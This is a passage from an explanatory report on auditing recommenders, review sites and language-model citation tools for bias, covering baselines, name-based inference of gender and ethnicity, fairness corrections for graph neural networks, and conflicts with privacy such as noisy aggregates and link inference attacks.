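Depending on the baseline, the same list disadvantages the minority severely, slightly or not at all. A random draw of 100 from all accounts would include eight or fewer minority accounts less than once in a thousand tries, while a random draw of 100 from active accounts would do so about three times in ten. Only the gap measured against all accounts is therefore clearly too large to be due to chance.

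A recommender that has hidden a group for years can look fair when activity or quality is the baseline. People may stop posting when nobody sees their posts, and only users who have been shown an account can rate it. A headcount baseline can make a recommender look biased when the difference comes from who chose to join and post. An auditor should report results for all three baselines and say which question each is used to answer.

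In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter by comparing the same people's algorithmic and reverse-chronological feeds from February 2023. The algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner. They concluded that the algorithm probably rewarded agitating posts and Musk's attention rather than political affiliation itself. This explains the gap, but right-leaning accounts still gained more visibility.

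### Who writes reviews, and whose reviews count

On a review site, data are often missing because people never got the chance to be reviewed. Airbnb, the home-rental platform, found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews than guests perceived as white or Asian. Guests without reviews are less likely to get a booking, and without a stay they can't earn a review. Some hosts also let guests book instantly only if every past host recommended them.

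Airbnb measures the result by perceived race, because hosts react to what they see. Fortune (2022) reports that the company took a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judged each guest's race from their first name and profile photo. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the share of requests that led to a confirmed booking:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
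| Guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

In 2021, guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking on Airbnb 8.6% of the time, against 5.9% for guests perceived as white. In 2023 the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%. Airbnb says that the gap nearly halved, which is true in percentage points, but guests perceived as Black still failed 1.37 times as often as guests perceived as white, down from 1.46 times. The rates leave out anyone who gave up before clicking "Reserve". Airbnb credits the improvement to changes such as easier instant booking, but without a control group it can't show how much each one contributed.

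Popular items crowd out others much as popular accounts do. Suppose two equally good cafés have 200 and 20 reviews. If visitors choose between them in proportion to their number of reviews, the ratio stays the same while the difference grows. If the site's first page shows only the café with more reviews, the other stops gaining any, and the ratio grows too. Ratings then depend on what the site displayed as well as what people liked.

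To filter out fake reviews, Yelp, a site best known for restaurant reviews, moves those that its software flags as suspect to a less visible page. Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, collected 707,658 reviews that Yelp recommended and 178,747 that it did not. The typical recommended review came from someone with 24 reviews and 21 friends, and the typical review that Yelp did not recommend came from someone with two reviews and no friends.

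This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the review's length, spelling, sentiment and an estimate of whether it was fake. Among the quarter of reviews from the least active writers, each additional review by the writer nearly doubled the odds of a recommendation. Among reviews from the most active writers, additional reviews made no difference. The evidence on friends is weaker, because in one quarter of the data having more friends was associated with lower odds.

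New accounts may also write more of the fake reviews, and the researchers' fake-review detector, trained on other data, may miss some. A fairer test would use only reviews known to be genuine, for instance because Yelp can confirm a visit, and compare how often the filter hides those written by new users and those written by established users. Outsiders lack the data to measure this difference in error rates.

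Singhal and colleagues also recorded Yelp's restaurant rankings in nine US cities, twice a day for 15 days. Restaurants in hotspots, defined as clusters of at least six restaurants, had, on average, 0.023 more exposure than others with the same stars, number of reviews and amenities. In the middle of a city's list, that is the difference between position 160 and about position 76. In Chicago the hotspots were in wealthier and more educated areas, so a ranking that favours hotspots also favours those areas. The regression explained only 8% of the variation in exposure, and it can't show whether Yelp rewards location or something associated with it.

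### Four ways to audit, and what each can prove

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | What the platform displayed to whom, at full scale | What another ranking would have displayed |
| Test accounts | Whether changing one detail of a user changes the output | Whether real users get the same treatment |
| Donated data | What real people see | Whether the volunteers are typical |
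| Randomised experiments | What the ranking causes | What would happen if everyone switched |

Internal logs are the most detailed source, and a platform can let outsiders query them without handing over individual records. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes how outside researchers audited 70 million LinkedIn feed-ranking events by sending queries that LinkedIn ran itself, with differential privacy applied to the answers. They compared each industry's share of posts with its share of US employment. This shows how LinkedIn differs from the workforce, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's decisions not to join.

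Auditors can use **test accounts** without the platform's cooperation. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, describes how auditors choose a question, design user profiles and sequences of actions, have bots or people carry them out, and record what the platform returns. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method with profiles coded as male and female, and found that YouTube recommended different political issues, ideological leanings and political figures to each. A simple model that recommends what similar users watched reproduced the difference, so YouTube could produce it without a rule about gender. Such a test isolates gender only if the accounts otherwise behave identically, whereas real men and women behave differently.

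**Donated data** avoid that problem. Efstratiou and colleagues used feeds that other researchers had collected from 806 US Twitter users. Because 77% of these users leaned left, the main analysis matched each of the 188 right-leaning users with a similar left-leaning one. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179.

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence about causes. Twitter kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on a chronological feed as a control group. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021; journal version 2022), Huszár, Belli and colleagues found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. The research team included Twitter staff and a paid consultant, and only Twitter could have run an experiment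 of that size.

Outside researchers can now do something similar on a smaller scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X (formerly Twitter) to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, several hundred also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each type of feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

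The experiment also showed a feedback loop. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. This estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 3 to 16 points. If it is even partly right, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow. Comparing a long-time user's two feeds will therefore tend to understate the algorithm's total effect.

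Formal audits are not necessarily more thorough than academic ones. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed audit reports that platforms commissioned under the EU's Digital Services Act. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two sites have different users. They also overlooked how people experience the recommendation controls.

### Comparing identical posts

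Some platforms publish their rankings, which lets auditors compare how posts with the same content rank. On Bluesky, a social network, anyone can build and share a feed. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) saved the top 50 posts of 1,366 Bluesky feeds about every ten minutes from February to April 2026. Across 250 feeds, they found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text by different authors that were close in age and competing for the same feed at the same moment. In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was not.

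Authors whose posts had not appeared in a feed before got less exposure. With exposure measured as 1 ÷ position, their copies lost 0.061, about the exposure of a post in position 16. A newcomer's copy ranked above that of a previously listed author only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time. None of the 304 post features the researchers tested, such as images or hashtags, explained the gap.

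Much of the duplicated text was headlines, greetings and fan hashtags, so the result may not carry over to original posts. Wang and Singhal also couldn't see how the feeds worked, and a feed that accepts posts only from approved members would produce the same pattern by design. Feed operators can repeat the comparison on their own logs and distinguish authors whom a rule excludes from authors whom the ranking places lower.

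## Auditing citation data and literature recommendations for bias

Tools that recommend papers or experts can skew visibility much as a social feed does, and most of them rely on a database of authors and citations. An auditor should check that database first, because its errors distort both the tool's output and the baseline used to judge that output.

### Missing journals and mixed-up authors

Web of Science and Scopus, the two main subscription databases, choose which journals to index, and English-language journals make up a disproportionate share of both. OpenAlex, a free alternative, covers many more journals. A database counts a citation only if it contains the citing paper. Suppose that 40 papers cite a Brazilian study of soil erosion, but 30 of them appeared in Portuguese-language journals that the database leaves out. The database then records only ten citations for the study. A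 similar study in English that also has 40 citations, 36 of them from indexed journals, seems to have had more than three times the influence.

Databases also have to match papers to the right person. Two chemists named Wei Zhang, with 900 and 300 citations, may be merged into one profile with 1,200. Someone who publishes as both "A. García" and "Ana García Márquez" may have their papers and citations split between two profiles. Merging is a particular problem for Chinese names, since many names written with different Chinese characters have the same spelling in Latin letters.

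These errors carry over into any model that learns from the records. A recommender that ranks scholars by citations places the merged Wei Zhang above both real ones and the split García below people who actually have fewer citations. A graph neural network averages over the merged profile's neighbours, who may come from two unrelated specialities, so the result describes neither chemist.

Merged names may already affect audits. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 language models to name scholars while playing the role of someone in one of five countries. When the role was set in Japan, the models named the most prominent scholars and gave the least varied lists by ethnicity and country. The researchers suggest that merged profiles of people with romanised Asian names could explain this, but they do not present it as a finding.

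A database's error rate can be much higher for people with common romanised names than it is overall. An auditor can measure this by sampling researchers from each name group and comparing their profiles with their own publication lists. Profiles that contain someone else's papers and profiles that lack some of the researcher's own need separate counts, because the first error inflates a record and the second shrinks it.

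### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Citation databases rarely record an author's gender or ethnicity, and asking millions of authors is impractical. Auditors therefore use software to infer both from names. The first *Whose Name Comes Up?* audit (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) tested this software on 460 physics authors whom human annotators had looked up online. The sample covered many languages and had roughly equal numbers of men and women.

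| Group | Labels that were right | Group members with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 98% |
| Men | 100% | 90% |
| Asian | 100% | 99% |
| White | 100% | 65% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 100% | 69% |
| Black | 100% | 63% |

The gender results look excellent, but they depend on the equal numbers of women and men. They imply that the software labelled about 5% of the men as women. In a field with 150 women and 850 men, the same error rates would give 147 women and 765 men labelled correctly, and about 44 men labelled as women. Women would seem to make up 20% of the field instead of 15%.

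This error cancels out only if it affects the recommended scholars and the baseline equally. If a tool mostly recommends people with names the software gets right, a list with exactly 15% women will seem to under-represent them against a baseline of 20%.

The ethnicity software leaves a name unlabeled when its confidence is low, which happens far less often with Asian names. If a field is 40% Asian, 45% white, 10% Hispanic and 5% Black, the labeled authors will be 50% Asian and 37% white. Gender software often can't determine gender from Chinese given names in Latin letters, so an auditor who drops the unclear names drops a disproportionate number of Chinese authors.

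Different programs can also assign different labels. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, checked their labels against those of other programs. After they removed the names that the programs could not classify, the gender labels agreed completely. For race, agreement was 0.56 to 0.68 with one program and 0.33 to 0.38 with another, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement.

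Labels guessed from names are best suited to testing whether a name changes how a reader or a model treats a paper, since both also have only the name. These labels are weaker evidence of who is missing from a list.

### How citation counts reinforce themselves

A list sorted by citations helps popular papers, just as a review site's first page helps popular cafés. Researchers call this the Matthew effect. Suppose two equally good papers have 12 and 8 citations, perhaps because one came out a few months earlier, and together they gain 20 new citations a year.

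| How readers choose | New citations a year | Total after five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On merit alone | 10 and 10 | 62 and 58 | 1.07 |
| In proportion to existing citations | 12 and 8 | 72 and 48 | 1.5 |
| From a sorted list whose top paper gets 80% of the citations | 16 and 4 | 92 and 28 | 3.3 |

The initial gap could also come from the database. If it had missed four citations to the second paper, the two papers would have started with the same number of citations, and the sorted list would have turned missing records into a nearly threefold difference in real citations.

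Language models that suggest references from memory may favor heavily cited papers, even without looking up citation counts, because the titles of those papers probably appear many more times in their training data.

### Recalling references from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, tested large language models for citation bias using 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. They hid the references in the introductions and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest replacements without searching the web. They then compared the suggestions with the 3,066 references the human authors had chosen.

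About 64% of the references GPT-4 suggested existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references humans chose. GPT-4 invented references more often where the humans had cited little-known work, so leaving out the invented ones could have skewed the comparison. But when the researchers compared each real suggestion with the reference it replaced, the gap in medians was still 1,257. The gap also persisted when they controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

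In a larger study that year, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from many fields. It consistently favoured highly cited work in every field. The generated references were about as relevant to each paper's content as the real ones, and they included fewer self-citations.

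Newer models also favor highly cited papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real references that ten models produced had median citation counts from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. Comparing the models with field medians overstates their part in the bias, because the papers that humans cite are also better known than the typical paper in a field. The human reference lists that Algaba and colleagues used are a fairer baseline.

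Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used that kind of baseline with six models. They masked more than 63,000 passages containing citations in 1,746 papers on language technology and had the models write replacements. The models again over-cited popular papers, especially in passages contrasting a paper with earlier work, where human authors more often cited recent, niche papers. The models were also less likely to criticise the work they cited, but they cited authors further from the writer's own circle of co-authors. A tool like this could therefore lead writers to cite their own circle less and popular papers more.

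The studies disagree about whether language models favor older papers. GPT-4's suggestions were older than the human choices in the 166 machine-learning papers, and the six models in 2026 also over-cited older work, but GPT-4o tended to suggest more recent references across the 10,000 papers. One possible reason is that authors in fast-moving fields cite work from the past few months, which may barely appear in a model's training data.

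### Choosing from a supplied list

Many literature tools search a database and then have a model pick from the results. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested the second step with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The study took 660 articles from 22 fields and up to 48 real references from each, and replaced the references' authors with invented ones whose names were clearly all male or all female. Each model saw an article's title and abstract and picked the ten references it judged most relevant. Every reference appeared under both kinds of name, so each paper could be compared with the same paper under names of the other gender.

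He measured bias as the difference between the selection rates of male-named and female-named papers, divided by their sum. The result is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if the model picks only male-named papers. For GPT-4o it was 0.042 when each gender was tested as the minority in its own pool, so a paper was about 9% more likely to be picked under male names. When women made up the majority, GPT-4o still picked male-named papers about 4% more often. Claude Sonnet favoured whichever gender was in the majority, also by about 4%. GPT-4o's bias was strongest in medicine and agriculture and weakest in the social sciences. An instruction not to prefer men or the majority made little difference.

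When a pool contained equal numbers of male-named and female-named papers, no model showed a significant gender difference. This is puzzling because a simple preference for men should appear there too. The bias may depend on one group standing out in the list, or it may be too small to detect in that comparison. The all-male and all-female teams made gender more obvious than it is in most real reference lists.

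Models can also concentrate citations even when they can't see who wrote a paper. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models randomly chosen sets of real papers, with details such as prestige hidden, and let them cite only a few. Models from different companies favoured the same papers, while experts who saw identical sets showed no shared preference. The models' preference came from the titles and abstracts. Using a mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration, so researchers who use different assistants may still cite the same work. The test covered only one topic.

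### Naming scholars

Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, and repeated each request three times. They compared the answers with 50 papers and 50 scholars per area that they had chosen by citation count and expert judgement. The shares of men, white scholars and scholars from developed countries did not differ significantly from this baseline. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the baseline contained, but not significantly more.

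The test could easily have missed a real difference. If 15% of the important scholars were women and a model named half that share, a comparison of 200 names with 200 others would miss the gap about one time in three. The results on popularity are harder to use. According to the abstract, the models favoured papers with more citations, but in the results section their average citation count is lower than the baseline's. The baseline was selected for high citation counts, and Tian and colleagues treated any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations as false, so a model could not get credit for suggesting a good but little-known paper.

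Barolo and colleagues compared the people recommended by six open models with the 468,090 authors in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). People based in the United States made up about 30% of these authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models also recommended too few people with Asian names and too many with white names. Nearly half of the recommendations from one model, Gemma 2, were Nobel laureates, who make up about 0.03% of scientists.

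Some of this skew follows from the questions. Someone who asks for the five most influential physicists should get people with far more citations than the average author. The skew towards established names is more worrying when the question is about early-career researchers. The study put each question to the models three times a day for a month, but Mixtral gave the same names every time, so the sample is smaller than it looks. It also counted a physicist as invented if the person had never published in an APS journal.

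In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues tested which of 100,000 physicists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised. Recognition rose with citations and was uneven across gender and geography.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a sequel to *Whose Name Comes Up?*, audited 22 models on physics and measured two things that people often confuse. Parity is highest when the list has the same mix of groups as the population. Diversity is highest when all groups have equal shares. For two groups, parity is 1 minus the gap between a group's share of the list and its share of the population. In a field with 15% women:

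| Women on the list | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

A list with no women scores 0.85 on parity, well above a balanced list, so an auditor who reports only parity could present the complete exclusion of a small group as a good result.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also tested changes that users can make. Asking for a balanced list made the results more diverse, but more of the names were wrong. Letting Gemini models search the web generally reduced gender and ethnic diversity, so a tool with web search needs its own audit.

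The 2026 audit by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues covered six disciplines and almost 929,000 queries. Asking for ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20, but the researchers point out that longer lists raise parity automatically. Random draws from a pool that is 15% women would average 0.75 for one name and 0.91 for ten. The choice of model explained little of the variation in who was represented, and the more accurate models were not clearly more representative.

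### Why the audits disagree

Tian and colleagues tested whether a list matches the present distribution of scholars, and He tested whether a paper has the same chance of being picked under a different author name. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. If 15% of equally good candidates are women and each is 9% less likely to be picked than a man, the women's share falls only to about 14%. A comparison of a few hundred names could not detect that difference, though the effect would add up over millions of reference lists.

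A model that ignores names may still recommend few women if it ranks by citations and women have fewer of them. Swapping author names would then reveal no bias, even though the share of women recommended would be far below their share of the field. A model that matches the field's current distribution also reproduces any unfairness that shaped it.

A model that suggests people without a search can name only those it learned about in training, and fame, country and language affect who they are. When a search supplies the candidates, what the model learned about people matters much less, but the search may already have left some out, so a name swap tests only the last step of a literature tool.

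Popularity bias is the best-supported result, since it appears in tests on thousands of papers, across fields and in models from 2023 to 2026. The evidence on gender is weaker and varies more by model. The experiment by He used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones.

### What an auditor of a literature tool should report

The audit report should name the database and its date, and give its coverage by language and country. It should also state how often different authors are merged into one record and how often one author is split across several, with separate rates for common romanised names. For guessed gender and ethnicity, it should name the software and give the number of names in each group that the software could not label, along with its accuracy on a hand-checked sample from the same field.

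The auditor should describe what the tool did, including whether it searched, recalled or chose from a list, how many items it returned, and how many of them it invented. If repeated questions produced the same list, the number of different lists is more informative than the number of questions.

The best baseline for popularity bias is the references that human authors chose for the same papers, split by year and field. To check for bias against groups of people, the auditor should compare the recommendations with both the whole field and the candidates that the search returned, which shows whether a group was lost in the search or in the later selection. Each group's share of the recommendations is easier to interpret than a parity score, and the report should give it with a margin of error and the share expected from a random list of the same length.

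The audit should include a name swap whenever the model can see who wrote a paper. The effects found so far are mostly below 10%, so detecting them takes thousands of selections per model. The auditor should then run the same lists with the names removed. If the recommendations hardly change, there is little reason to show the model the names.

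## Correcting bias, and where that conflicts with privacy

Data holders who find a gap between groups in an audit can change the data, how the model learns from links, or the order of the results. Any of these corrections can reduce accuracy, and most require knowing who belongs to which group, information that privacy rules discourage data holders from recording.

### Changing the data

Some gaps arise because people are missing from the data. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of groups that rarely received support in the past and so rarely appear in the records. Comparing error rates among current applicants can't detect this exclusion, so the holder also has to examine how it recruits and admits people. Reweighting doesn't help, because missing records can't be weighted.

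If the groups are present but the links are skewed, the holder can edit the network before training. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes one such method, EDITS, which changes links and node attributes to reduce discrimination between groups. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) tested EDITS on link prediction in Polblogs, a network of US political blogs. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a link. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among pairs that are actually linked.

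| Method | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec, uncorrected | 35 points | 26 points | 76% |
| Fairwalk | 14 points | 3 points | 67% |
| Graph neural network, uncorrected | 20 points | 9 points | 89% |
| EDITS | 6 points | 1 point | 66% |

EDITS nearly closed both gaps, but it also lost more than half of the uncorrected graph neural network's advantage in AUC over guessing, which gives 50%.

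A data holder can also train on a synthetic network. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) generates synthetic networks with less structural bias and reports a better trade-off on a score that combines accuracy with both gaps. That score can improve even if accuracy or one of the gaps gets worse, so the separate figures matter more.

### Changing how the model learns from links

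node2vec takes random walks through a network and gives similar numbers to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. Fairwalk changes the walk. At each step it groups the neighbours by the sensitive attribute, picks a group with equal odds, then picks a neighbour from that group, as *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) explains. Suppose Mira is linked to nine majority accounts and one minority account. An ordinary walk moves from her to the minority account 10% of the time, and Fairwalk does so 50% of the time.

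On Polblogs, correcting node2vec for bias cut the parity gap from 35 points to 14 but lowered the AUC from 76% to 67%. An uncorrected graph neural network had a gap of 20 points and a much higher AUC, so a data holder still using node2vec could get most of the reduction in the gap, and better accuracy, by switching models.

Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, extended the idea to graph neural networks by giving more weight to links with under-represented neighbours. If Mira's nine majority neighbours each post ten times a week and her one minority neighbour posts six times, the plain average is 9.6. With equal weight for each group, it is 8. One person now has half the weight, which makes the average less stable.

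FairGNN trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's group from the main model's internal representation of that person, and penalises the main model when the adversary succeeds. The main model therefore learns representations that help with its task but reveal little about the group. When the data holder knows the group of only some people, FairGNN estimates the rest.

Surma and colleagues tested these methods on two samples of Pokec and on a Twitter network of about 400 basketball players. Adversarial training and edge weighting were among the most effective at reducing both gaps while keeping reasonable accuracy. For one type of model on the basketball network, adversarial training alone did well on equal opportunity but poorly on parity, and adding edge weights fixed the parity problem. But the basketball test set had only about 78 players, so a few predictions could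 change the ranking of methods.

Later work also covers individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly. In *FairExpand* (2025), stronger correction lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on most of the datasets. The paper concludes that the method preserves performance, but this is true only when the correction is mild.

### Reordering the results

The holder can also rearrange the model's output without changing the model. FA\*IR, a 2017 method that Ferrara cites, sets a minimum number of minority entries for every list length, based on what a random draw would plausibly produce. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of candidates and the holder accepts a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a randomly drawn list as unfair. A random draw leaves the minority out of the first ten places 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and out of the first 11 places 9% of the time, so the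 first ten may contain no minority account but the first 11 must contain at least one. The method fills each place with the best-scoring remaining account, and takes the best remaining minority account instead only when the list would otherwise fall below the minimum.

The earlier list of 100 recommended accounts included eight from the minority. Under this rule it would need at least 15, before FA\*IR adjusts for testing many list lengths at once. With exactly 15, the ratio of selection rates would rise from 0.35 to 0.71. If users had a 5% chance of following each of the seven accounts removed and a 4% chance of following each replacement, the list would lose 0.07 expected follows. That is less than 1% of the total if the average chance is 8%. These chances come from the model's scores, so if those scores are too low for minority accounts, the true loss is smaller.

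### When one measure improves and another gets worse

A bias correction can look successful on the chosen measures while doing harm elsewhere. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined models that predict which customers will default on credit card debt. One corrected model, FairSIN, had small gaps between groups on both parity and equal opportunity, but its false positive rate was close to 100% because it labelled nearly everyone a defaulter. A model that flags every customer has no gap on either measure because it treats the groups identically, and neither measure counts the customers it wrongly flags.

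FairGSE, the method Ye and colleagues propose, gives every link a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training so that information flows more evenly across groups. It reduced false positives by 39% compared with earlier corrected models, for a similar improvement in fairness. A 39% cut from a rate near 100% would still leave about 60% of reliable customers wrongly flagged. Ye and colleagues also state a theorem that sets an upper limit on the false positive rate. The limit can't hold for every model, because a model that flags everyone has a rate of 100% whatever the weights, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

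Correcting bias with EDITS on Polblogs reduced the overall parity gap but increased disparity at the shortest distance in the network. *k-hop Fairness*, which scores disparity separately by network distance, reports a score of 0.77 at that distance with EDITS, compared with 0.56 for the uncorrected graph neural network.

Better engineering can't remove all of these conflicts. Suppose 20% of one group and 30% of another will default. A perfect model flags every defaulter and nobody else, so its equal opportunity gap is zero, but its parity gap is ten points. Closing the parity gap would require deliberately misclassifying some people. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that fairness between groups can conflict with fairness between individuals, and either can conflict with accuracy.

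Correcting bias requires choosing a fairness measure, but leaving a model uncorrected is also a choice between measures, and usually one that nobody has defended. The holder should say which error does the most harm, to whom, and why the chosen measure captures it. Equal opportunity suits cases where the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, such as whether people repaid loans. Parity is more defensible where past skew shaped the outcomes themselves, as when users rarely followed minority accounts because the site rarely showed them. The holder should also publish the results on the other measures, including error rates, so that people disadvantaged by the choice can object.

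### Auditing without keeping the attribute

All these measures depend on knowing each person's group. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, note that most fair methods for networks assume full demographic data, which holders rarely have for privacy and legal reasons. There are four main ways to get the information:

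| Source | Who learns a person's group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The holder | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Inference from names, photos or links | The holder, as a guess | Errors, and people never agreed to it |
| Trusted third party | The third party | Hard to arrange in practice |
| Aggregated reporting | Ideally nobody new | Too coarse or noisy for small groups |

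Self-reported ethnicity is the most accurate for people who answer, but the audit will understate the gap if people who feel badly treated are less willing to tell the platform theirs.

Inferring people's group membership avoids having to ask for it, but errors in the inference tend to hide differences between groups. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 10% and 20%, and software labels 90% of each group correctly, the measured rates are 11% and 19%, so a gap of ten points looks like eight. Inference also creates the sensitive record that the rules were meant to prevent. Song and Palanisamy offer their attribute inference attack as an audit tool, partly because standard fairness measures missed some of the bias in their networks, but an auditor who uses it is carrying out the attack.

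A trusted third party can hold the attribute and match it to the results, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports that access to such data remains difficult. It proposes combining separate datasets, such as a company's results and public statistics, and calculating every answer consistent with both. If a site selects 40% of users in a district that is 90% minority, the minority's selection rate must be between 33% and 44%. If the district were 30% minority, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The method therefore gives narrower ranges where groups live apart.

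The third party should draw its own sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that choose which records the auditor sees. With the earlier list, a company could submit all eight minority accounts it selected and only 62 of those it didn't. The minority's selection rate would appear to be 11.4%, almost the same as the majority's 11.5%, when it is really 4%.

In aggregated reporting, people can add noise to their own answers before sending them, as in randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Each person gives their true group with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. If 20% of people belong to the minority, about 35% will report that they do (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), and the auditor can use that figure to estimate the true 20%. With 10,000 people, the typical error in the estimate is 87 people, or 0.9 percentage points. For the 100 accounts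 on the list, it is about nine people, more than the eight minority accounts the auditor is trying to count.

### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy has the same problem. At ε = 0.1, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 14 (√2 ÷ 0.1), whatever the size of the group:

| Group size | Noise as a share of the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 71% |
| 200 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% |

If four of the 20 people appear on a recommended list, the published number could easily be −10 or 18. The audit would show whether the largest group was treated fairly but reveal almost nothing about the smallest. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists this as a hazard because noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify systemic bias.

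Raising ε to 1 for the group of 20 alone would cut the noise to 1.4, or 7% of the group's size, but would give those 20 people weaker protection than everyone else. Combining several years of data or merging similar groups avoids this, but can hide a recent change or a difference between the merged groups.

Many data holders refuse to publish figures for groups of fewer than ten people, which removes those groups from the audit. Splitting 200 minority accounts by five age bands and six regions gives 30 cells with fewer than seven people on average, so most of them would be left out. Readers may take a missing row to mean there was no problem. The audit report should list the groups it couldn't measure, and someone with authorised access should check those groups without publishing their figures.

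### Some groups are easier to attack

Privacy protection can also be unequal in its results. Zhong, Yu and colleagues, in *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, tested how well an attacker who already knows some links can infer others from a model's predictions. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for one type of model, on test sets where half the pairs were linked:

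| Network | Links between women | Links between men |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 89% | 75% |
| Pokec | 69% | 58% |
| Spammer | 56% | 79% |

Women's links were more exposed on two networks and men's on the third, so gender itself doesn't explain the difference. Group size also had almost no correlation with the attack's success. Density, the share of possible links in a group that exist, had the largest effect, and sparse groups were more vulnerable. A person with few neighbours has a larger influence on each neighbour's prediction, so linked pairs are easier to tell apart from unlinked ones.

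As with other link attacks, precision would be much lower in a real network, where few pairs are linked, but the gap between groups would remain. On Spammer, if the attack errs equally often on linked and unlinked pairs, flagging a pair multiplies the odds of a link by about 3.7 for two men and 1.3 for two women.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, grouped pairs of people by the model's predictions instead of by demographics. Links between people in different predicted classes were generally easier to infer, and on one credit network the attack's AUC differed by about 25 points between groups. In one dataset, a separate threshold for pairs in different classes raised the attack's success rate on those pairs from 63% to 98%, but its success rate over all pairs barely changed from 51%. Much of the gain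 probably comes from correctly classifying pairs as unlinked, because the new threshold is based on the assumption that most of them are.

Which group is more exposed can also depend on the measure. Agbaje and Olufowobi (2026), in *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks*, found that, with one way of comparing predictions on the citation network Cora, the attack had a higher AUC for links between classes (92%) than for links within a class (75%). But when the attack was limited to one false alarm per 1,000 unlinked pairs, it found 16% of the links between classes and 23% of those within a class. Zhong and colleagues reject this strict measure for comparing groups because a single threshold gives each group a different false-alarm rate. A tester can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the false-alarm rates match,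 and can then report both measures.

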